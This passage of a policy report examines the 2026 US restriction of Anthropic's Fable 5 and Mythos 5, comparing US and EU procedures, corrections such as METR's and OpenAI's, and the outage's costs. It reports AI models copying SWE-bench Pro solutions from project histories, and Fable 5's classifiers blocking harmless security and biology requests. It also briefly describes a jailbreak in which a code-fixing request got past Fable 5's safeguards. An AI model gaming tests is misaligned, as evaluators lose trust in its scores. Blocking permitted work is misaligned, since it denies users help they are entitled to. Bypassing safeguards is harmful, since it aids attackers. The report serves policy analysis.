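Ten days before the letter, President Trump had set up a voluntary route for the same kind of concern. A participating developer submits a model, and government testers measure its hacking ability with classified tests. If the model passes a classified threshold, the director of the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model". The government's early access of up to 30 days applies only after this designation, and the developer works with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

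An early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and a later one set the period at 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could fit the review around their other pre-release work without delaying a launch. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him as saying that the 30 days were calendar days and that the review was meant only for a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice.

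The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In practice, developers have strong reasons to cooperate, especially after seeing in June how the government could limit a model's distribution. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

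The order also gives one official a lot of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies that have fallen out with the administration.

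### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before the new system was ready, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The request was reportedly prompted by worries about hacking like those that led to the order against Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. On June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

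OpenAI agreed but objected in public. It called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from the people and businesses that needed them (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

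The delay was much less disruptive than the Fable 5 shutdown, but OpenAI had even less to contest than Anthropic did. Public accounts describe a general worry about the model's abilities and no specific finding that OpenAI could rebut. Because the delay was only requested, OpenAI also had no order to challenge in court. It could legally have refused, but that would have been a large risk two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline.

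### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to write detailed rules for the voluntary reviews. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not tell whether the text was final. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that officials still had not released it.

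As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how it handles a disputed finding. It may let a developer see the test results and ask for a second test, or it may leave everything to the NSA. The secrecy also favours developers that have seen the threshold, because the others can't prepare for it or argue that their models fall below it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups from both left and right want the White House to publish the text.

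On September 29 the administration added the White House accord, a one-page document that six companies signed. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and make sure the company fixes problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

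After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This would give an auditor a way to raise an alarm with the company's board. The commitments include no way to settle a disagreement between a company and the government.

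### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act sets out a much fuller procedure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, so it could not have used that power over Fable 5 in June. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

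An alarm can start with the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the Commission if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. An alert does not restrict anything, so the panel can issue one on fairly early evidence.

The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91, and its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. For these evaluations, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Act leaves the details of the evaluations to separate Commission rules.

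Article 93 then allows the Commission to tell a developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern only for measures that reduce a risk. A recall is harsher, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", which gives developers no clear standard of proof. The Commission would still need good evidence to defend a recall in court, because EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate.

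Under Article 94, the developer has a right to be heard before the Commission acts. This right comes from an older EU product safety law, which gives companies at least 10 working days to respond and requires the authority to state the exact grounds for its decision. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

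If the same rules had applied to Anthropic from June 12, its 10 working days would have ended on June 26. An ordinary hearing would have left Fable 5 online for those two weeks, which is far too long if attackers had a dangerous jailbreak. The Commission would have had to decide whether the case was urgent, and it would have needed a reason to call it urgent.

During talks with the AI Office, the developer can also propose measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make them binding and close the case without having to decide whether the original alarm was right. A commitment like Anthropic's new classifier might qualify.

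A developer that still disagrees normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The restriction stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so the courts have not had time to decide how much evidence a recall requires.

Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider its decision to designate a model as a systemic risk, but only after six months and with detailed new reasons. A successful request would change the duties that apply to the model. The Act has no similar timetable for reconsidering a recall.

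### How the procedures compare

The table compares the three procedures. The rules for voluntary reviews remain secret, so the column on them includes what the public knows about the GPT-5.6 request.

| | US export-control letter | US voluntary review | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence required** | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use; no public test standard | A classified threshold for review; no public standard for delaying a release | A "serious and substantiated concern" for risk reduction; "necessary and appropriate" for a recall |
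| **Reasons given** | Legal grounds, but in June no details of the danger | No public requirement | Exact grounds |
| **Time limit** | None; it lasts until the department changes or withdraws it | Up to 30 days of government access before partners; no public limit on a partners-only release | At least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases; no fixed end to a restriction |
| **Independent review** | None before the order | None that is public | The Commission can appoint independent experts but does not have to |
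| **Appeal** | An internal appeal at most, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | No public procedure; the developer can legally decline | The EU courts |
| **Publication** | The government does not normally publish the letters; the press obtained this one | Officials had not released the framework by September 10 | No express duty to publish a restriction |

The EU gives developers the clearest rights, and the Commission must explain its decision to the developer. It does not have to make that explanation public, so a customer who loses access might learn little more than Anthropic's customers did in June.

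### The case for speed, discretion and secrecy

Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He expects the government to write more rules on the release of leading models, but thinks the executive order is enough of a framework for now. On this view, officials need to be able to act within hours on an unforeseen danger, and a detailed law's list of dangers would soon be out of date.

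Sacks presented the June order as a reluctant last resort. Whatever Anthropic did in June, another developer might refuse to fix or withdraw a model while attackers were already using a serious jailbreak. A government that had to wait for a hearing could not intervene in the meantime.

Large companies might also shape any new law to suit themselves. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Using existing laws avoids this, but a secret framework that mainly the largest companies have seen may give them a similar advantage.

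Secrecy is easiest to defend when it keeps a working attack from the public or protects an intelligence source, and much harder to defend when it keeps the evidence from the developer. Anthropic already had Fable 5's weights and a report it believed to be Amazon's, so officials protected little by withholding technical details from the one company that could repair the safeguards. If some of the evidence came from spying, officials could have given it to Anthropic employees with security clearance. The four House members had offered to hold a classified meeting if one was needed.

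### The case for a process set by law

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it asked for a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in saying so then, but a few days before the order, Amodei had also argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

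People with less at stake have reached similar conclusions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for everyone. Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to set the standards and the procedure if the government wants to switch leading models on and off. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the August framework, arguing that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate such an important technology.

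A law could also give the government more power than it has now. A developer that believed its model was harmless could refuse the review, because the executive order can't compel it to submit the model. It could also challenge the export-control letter in court and perhaps win. Officials who think these models are dangerous therefore have their own reason to want a clear law.

Congress would have to decide how much imperfection to accept. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a rule requiring models nobody can jailbreak might rule out useful models altogether. A law that merely banned "unsafe" models would leave officials with the same discretion they had in June.

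It would also have to decide who checks the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. But the Pentagon, which already has contracts with the centres, would choose which ones to use. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon in June, so it might reasonably have doubted that such a centre was neutral. A panel that included testers from outside the defence establishment would be easier for both sides to trust.

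Congress could let the Commerce Department restrict a model immediately, but require it to give the developer written reasons within two days and let independent testers examine the evidence. The restriction would lapse after two weeks unless those testers confirmed a serious danger. Under such a law, officials could still have taken Fable 5 offline on June 12, but to keep it offline after June 26, they would have had to show that Amazon's technique did more than find flaws that other models could find.

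## How are alarms withdrawn or corrected?

The June order had no end date, so it lasted until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it on June 30. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could then return, but nobody had settled whether the alarm was correct.

A withdrawal lifts a restriction, whether or not people still accept the finding behind it. A correction is a public explanation of how the finding was wrong or overstated. A government can withdraw a restriction without correcting the finding, as one did in June, and a developer can correct a finding but keep its safeguards. Restrictions on AI models can end in four ways.

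| Ending | What outsiders learn about the original danger | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone declares the finding wrong** | It was absent, or smaller than people thought | None known |
| **The developer fixes the flaw** | Little, because the fix changes the model | Fable 5 |
| **The restriction lapses without explanation** | Almost nothing | The 13-day limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| **Lasting conditions replace the restriction** | Someone considers the risk acceptable while the conditions hold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

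Fable 5 is in the table twice because Anthropic both repaired the model's safeguards and made promises to the government. A court can also strike down a restriction. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's separate "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. But such a ruling is about the government's conduct, so a judge can make it without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

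### The letter of June 30

Lutnick explained the withdrawal by citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a controlled item reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it, such as a foreign intelligence service. The word "now" suggests that the risk had fallen since June 12, but Lutnick did not say how high it had been or what had reduced it. Officials may have been satisfied by the repair, found Amazon's technique less useful than they had feared, or come to trust the company more.

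He came closest to defending the original alarm when he credited Anthropic with steps "to address the risks associated with" the models (quoted in Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). That wording implies that there were real risks, but not that Amazon's finding was one of them or was serious enough to justify taking the models offline.

According to the letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick introduced the first commitment with the words "among other things", so there may be others. The commitment on protocols is broader than the June order, which covered only two models.

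These commitments matter most for Mythos 5. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier but announced no similar change to Mythos 5, yet Lutnick withdrew the controls on both. He had already written on June 26 that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5 to return to selected organisations, Axios reported. Four days later he dropped the legal requirement to limit the model to those organisations, though Anthropic said it would keep coordinating with the government as it gave more partners access.

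Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The clause probably adds little to the department's legal power, because the department already reads the law as allowing it to send another letter at any time, but it gives officials a reason to cite if they do. Because the clause covers changed circumstances, the controls could also return even if Anthropic keeps all its commitments.

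Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) is the closest public reading of the letter. The law firm points out that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm is not a neutral observer, because one of the article's two authors represented Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order. But readers can easily confirm these gaps from the passages that journalists have quoted.

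Anthropic published a longer list of commitments on the same day. It promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them, to provide dedicated teams and a significant share of computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

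Neither side has said which of these promises count as commitments under the letter. If Anthropic provided less computing power than officials expected, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken a condition for keeping its models online.

On August 3, five Democratic senators complained in Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the department and Anthropic had reached their agreement "outside of public view". They asked for the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and for the process by which a company can rebut a finding. They also asked how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make, including informal requests made while an export control is possible. Without such a record, a later official might enforce a condition that nobody remembers agreeing to, or drop one without knowing why it was imposed.

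### Has anyone said the finding was wrong?

Neither the government nor Amazon appears to have said publicly that the finding was wrong or overstated. Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before Congress in July. When Axios asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Dario Amodei, he replied that he trusted Anthropic and added, "They've done what we asked." Lutnick was judging the company's behaviour, and he could have said the same whether Amazon's finding was alarming or trivial.

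Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the report by Amazon's researchers, but it has not publicly endorsed or disputed Anthropic's account of what the researchers found.

Anthropic has consistently argued that the government overreacted, but its description of the finding changed. On June 12 it said it had seen a demonstration involving a few minor, previously known flaws, and called the order a misunderstanding. On June 30 it acknowledged that the model had also written code to exploit one flaw, and called the behaviour "a borderline case" for its safeguards. It still maintained that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In effect, Anthropic was saying that the finding was real but overstated, which counts as a correction only if readers trust the company's account of its own product.

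Fortune (2026) relayed a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Officials have not publicly confirmed or withdrawn that claim. If the claim was false, they should have corrected it separately.

### Why everyone could claim success

Everyone could accept the agreement without changing their mind about the finding. The government could say it had found a danger, forced a fix and obtained promises about future models. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory approval of new models.

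Anthropic got its models back. It could cite its own tests, in which weaker models matched Fable 5, and CAISI's reported praise for both its old and new safeguards. If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, the case for the order looks weaker, because those were the ones Amazon had bypassed. Amazon could say that a flaw it had reported was now fixed, and it never had to defend its unpublished paper.

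Ending the dispute without a verdict made some sense, because customers needed Fable 5 back more than they needed a verdict, and insisting on one might have kept the model offline for much longer. But the next developer to face such an order won't know whether officials still think a jailbreak like Amazon's is enough to justify it. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but said the administration's AI policy illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

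The department could have avoided this trade-off by lifting the controls on June 30 and reporting in August, once it had time to check, whether the June evaluation had held up.

### METR's correction of its time horizons

Organisations that measure AI abilities have been more open about their mistakes. METR publishes an estimate called a time horizon for leading models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks:

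success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR explained that its software had been penalising large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point to longer tasks and so overstated their time horizons. METR made the penalty negligible on March 3, and recent models' estimates fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell 17%, from about 14.5 hours to just under 12.

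The mistake overstated the 50% time horizon but understated the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. By METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if a flatter curve lowers β to 0.5. The flattened curves had therefore made models look less reliable than they were, and lowering both horizons would have made the 80% figures less accurate.

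On March 20 a METR researcher published the faulty formula, the reason it was wrong and its effect on each model. The researcher also tested other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, some of which changed the estimates more than the mistake had. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Fitting different curves lowered recent models' estimates by up to 35%. The researcher thought the choice of tasks created even more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

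*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, had already used the old figures to calculate that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, models would make up for a 20% cut in about five weeks, so the correction hardly changes the broad trend. It matters more to anyone who had compared a single model with a fixed limit, such as 14 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the code and raw data, and keeps the results of the original 2025 method alongside the current ones. But METR did not change the name of the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, when it made the March correction, so readers need the date of a figure labelled "Time Horizon 1.1" to tell whether it comes from before or after the correction.

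### OpenAI's retraction of a coding test

OpenAI corrected its advice on coding tests twice in five months. In February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, it told researchers to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and switch to SWE-bench Pro. Both tests run automated checks on changes a model makes to real software projects. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

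OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company reached that estimate. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of all 731. A separate review, in which five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

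Some faulty checks lower scores by rejecting correct solutions that lack details missing from the instructions, while others raise scores by accepting incomplete work. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share of sound tasks under either count, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some models may have done so by cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

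The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also used the test for a public dashboard of AI progress, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. OpenAI said that evaluations like this one inform its own release and safety decisions, but it did not identify any decision that the faulty scores had affected. Readers therefore cannot tell whether anyone needs to reconsider anything they did because of the test.

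Neither correction released a model from a restriction. As of December 2026, no developer or government is known to have restricted an AI model over a safety finding and later announced that the finding was wrong. Developers may have made such corrections privately. Or perhaps nobody goes back to check, since a developer can usually get a model released sooner by adding safeguards than by proving it never needed them. An official who admits to a false alarm will also be blamed for the disruption it caused, whereas METR lost little by admitting a mistake in its software.

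### The diabetes drug rosiglitazone

In a well-documented case from medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the drug rosiglitazone because of disputed evidence, then lifted the restriction after reviewing the evidence again. Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999, and by 2006 its sales were about $3 billion a year.

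In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that combined the results of 42 trials. They estimated that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the true increase could have been negligible or very large.

The result rested on only 86 heart attacks among roughly 15,600 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among roughly 12,300 in the comparison groups. Nissen and Wolski were right to compare patients within each trial before combining the results, because the trials divided their patients unevenly, and several that put most of them on rosiglitazone were short and saw few heart attacks. Dividing the totals instead gives rates of 0.55% and 0.59%, which misleadingly makes the drug look slightly safer. But other statisticians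 showed that the increase in heart attacks was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, under different methods of handling trials with no heart attacks.

GlaxoSmithKline was already running a trial called RECORD, which followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Patients on rosiglitazone had 64 heart attacks and those on older drugs had 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer found cases that the trial's staff seemed to have handled in rosiglitazone's favour.

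In September 2010 the FDA limited rosiglitazone to patients who were already taking it or could not control their diabetes with other medicines. European regulators suspended it. The FDA also halted a trial comparing rosiglitazone with its closest rival, pioglitazone. It was hard to justify giving more volunteers a drug that might be dangerous, but stopping the trial removed the best chance of finding out whether it was.

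The FDA instead had GlaxoSmithKline pay for an independent review of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University used the patient records to judge again which deaths, heart attacks and strokes had occurred. Their results were almost the same as the original. Patients on rosiglitazone had these events at 0.95 times the rate of the comparison group (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.17). In November 2013, after 38 months, the FDA announced it was lifting the restrictions on who could get the drug. It dropped the remaining special requirements in 2015.

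The review did not prove Nissen and Wolski wrong. For heart attacks alone, Duke estimated a 13% increase, with an interval from a 20% decrease to a 59% increase. That range includes both zero effect and the 43% increase in the odds reported in 2007. The FDA acknowledged that some uncertainty remained. In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues analysed individual patients' data from many of the trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 17%, again with a range that included zero effect. The case is therefore a correction of how confident regulators had been rather than a proven false alarm.

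Lifting the restrictions did not restore rosiglitazone's use. Sales had already fallen to about $1.2 billion by 2009, before the restrictions, because doctors had read the 2007 study. By 2013 only about 3,000 Americans were still taking the drug. Doctors had other drugs to prescribe by then, and rosiglitazone still carried an undisputed warning about heart failure. It never returned to the European market.

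The alarm also changed the rules for other drugs. From December 2008, the FDA expected makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events before approval, and usually a 30% increase afterwards. It kept those limits when it lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone, and proposed replacing them only in 2020. The required trials were expensive, but some of them showed that newer diabetes drugs protect the heart.

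In both the drug case and the Fable 5 case, officials restricted a product on early evidence and later removed the restriction without fully settling the original question. But a drug's chemistry does not change, so Duke could re-examine evidence about the same product that had caused the alarm. Anthropic altered Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned, so tests of the current version cannot show what the June version would have done. A review like Duke's would require Anthropic to preserve the old model and its old safeguards for testers.

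Outsiders could also check the claim about rosiglitazone because Nissen and Wolski had published it, along with the trials they used. Amazon's paper and the government's tests are still private. AI is easier to investigate in other respects. Researchers needed years to count enough heart attacks, but a tester can run a prompt on several models in an afternoon, so a review as careful as Duke's would not have to take 38 months.

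### What a usable correction contains

A correction should first restate the original claim, including the exact model and version, so that people don't correct a finding nobody made. When the order first became public, an official told Axios that a company had jailbroken Mythos, but the later dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards.

The withdrawal or correction then presents the new evidence in enough detail for someone else to check it. Outsiders can rerun METR's calculations but not Anthropic's comparison of models.

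The correction should then identify the cause of the error, because the same mistake may affect other findings. Once METR had explained the faulty penalty, anyone using the same method could check for it. If a tester overstated a jailbreak because they never tried it on a weaker model, their earlier reports need checking too. If a finding was originally correct but a repair has since made it out of date, the notice should state this so that nobody mistakes it for an admission of a false alarm.

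People also need to know which restrictions have ended. The FDA removed limits on who could get rosiglitazone but kept the warning about heart failure, and a doctor who heard only that regulators had "cleared" the drug might not have known that the warning remained. For Fable 5, the licence requirement is gone, but the new classifier and the commitments remain. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to block fewer harmless requests. It isn't clear whether the company needs the government's agreement to loosen it.

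Notice that an alarm has been withdrawn or corrected has to reach everyone who acted on it. When the FDA eased its restrictions on rosiglitazone in 2013, it required the drug's makers to offer doctors training on the new evidence. Spencer Fane notes that Fable 5's business customers got no notice from the government when the controls began or when they ended. People who rely on second-hand reports may also get the details wrong. Johnson wrote that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique 99.9% of the time, but Anthropic claimed only "over 99%". Johnson's figure means that one attempt in a thousand gets through, while Anthropic's allows for almost one in a hundred.

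The table applies these requirements to Fable 5.

| Part of a correction | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Original claim** | Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to fix code | Amazon's paper, and the government's own statement of the danger |
| **New evidence** | Anthropic's comparison with other models, and its account of CAISI's view | The prompts and success rates, and results from CAISI and the NSA |
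| **Cause of any error** | Anthropic's early description of the order as a misunderstanding | Whether officials think they misjudged anything |
| **Status of each restriction** | The licence requirement has ended, and the new classifier is in use | The full commitments, and what would bring the controls back |
| **Who must be told** | Lutnick wrote to Anthropic and posted on X; Anthropic told its users | Any notice from the government to the customers who lost access |

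The government could fill several of these gaps, for example by saying whether its own test results changed between June 12 and June 30. If the answer depends on secret intelligence, the department could give the full evidence to the congressional committees that oversee it and publish only the conclusion.

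## What did the Fable 5 shutdown cost, and what changed afterwards?

Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and nobody appears to have published a figure for the total cost to them or to Anthropic. The best data are on Anthropic's revenue, which shows little sign of the outage. Most other claims about the damage are predictions made in June or opinions from people with a stake in the dispute.

### Lost sales and lost customers

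Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the three months to June 30, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), which summarises the company's IPO filing. That was more than double the previous quarter's revenue of about $4.7 billion, and the export controls began and ended within those three months.

Growth that fast could easily hide a substantial loss. Revenue in the quarter averaged about $127 million a day. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, and half of that spending moved to other Claude models during the outage, Anthropic lost about $115 million over 18 days, or only 1% of the quarter's revenue. Both shares are guesses, because the company has not said how much it earned from Fable 5 or lost without it.

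Growth slowed to 45% in the next quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. The shutdown is an unlikely cause, since Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services from the first day of that quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, does not mention the shutdown and blames the slowdown on the unpopularity of several Claude Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and concerns about how Fable 5 retains customers' data. Customers who left in June and did not return could still have contributed, but nobody has counted them.

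According to the filing, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means that its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This is good evidence against a mass departure of customers, but it can't rule out a smaller one. If two of ten equal customers left and the other eight each spent a little over eleven times as much as before, the figure would still be 900%.

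Some businesses did move away from Fable 5, but apparently because of its price. A late-August Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* (2026), describes companies switching to cheaper models from OpenAI and Chinese developers to avoid overpaying for Anthropic's flagship.

FutureSearch forecast how the order would affect Anthropic's value and the date of its share sale, and repeated the forecast after the controls ended. The second forecast raised the company's estimated value 90 days later in a bad outcome from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch judged that lifting the order had undone half to three-quarters of the damage to the worst outcomes. These are one forecaster's estimates of what investors might do, so they do not show that anyone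 lost money.

By early October, *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report in Mint, put the company's possible value at $2 trillion. Anthropic still listed the June controls among its business risks and warned that similar actions could recur and harm its reputation, whatever their outcome. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers another shutdown possible, but not that the first one was expensive.

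### Interrupted security work

The security experts who opposed the order said it had taken the best models away from defenders. They did not say how many repairs were delayed or how many attacks defenders would otherwise have stopped, and no later survey of security teams appears to have measured either.

Losing Fable 5 itself may have done only modest harm. It had been on sale for only three days, so few teams can have come to depend on it, although Legion LegalTech said it had. Critics of the order also said that other models, which defenders could still use, could do the work in Amazon's report. If they were right, defenders lost little ability to do that kind of work when Fable 5 went offline, though attackers had also gained little from the jailbreak.

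Losing Mythos 5 was probably more serious, because Anthropic had given it to selected organisations to find software flaws that other models miss. Organisations on the government's list lost access for two weeks, and others waited longer. If one of them had been about to find a severe flaw in widely used software, the delay gave attackers at least two more weeks to find it first. No organisation is known to have reported such a case, though one might well keep it secret.

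### Harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks

The new classifier is still in use now that the order has ended, and Anthropic says it flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. The company has not published the rate of mistaken blocks for either classifier, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase is.

Some of the overblocking began at launch. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) on June 9 that the company knew the safeguards would initially block some harmless requests. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions would include a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to CSO, a security publication. But Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

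For security workers, whose ordinary questions often resemble an attacker's, the rate could be much higher than the 5% average. Anthropic's own classification, published in July, lists incident response and debugging as harmless uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. But the company also says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk tasks that are useful to both attackers and defenders, such as listing the services that a system exposes to the public internet. Lee's experience suggests that the safeguards were already interfering with defensive work before the June order, so the new classifier accounts only for any additional interference.

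Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about tighter limits on coding, blocked questions on basic biology and usage limits for subscribers. Only the coding complaints clearly fit the new classifier. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions since the launch, and the usage limits were a commercial decision.

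Katie Moussouris had predicted that a fix would slow defenders down. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that Anthropic's admission about routine coding proved her right, because coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She also argued that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they must rely on whatever Fable 5 will do. She is persuasive about who is affected, but she doesn't measure how often. Some flagged users may lose little, since Opus 4.8 can handle many routine repairs.

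Anthropic loosened a different safeguard on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained biology classifier had cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, described harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Fable 5 now answers ordinary health questions much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains largely unavailable to professional biologists.

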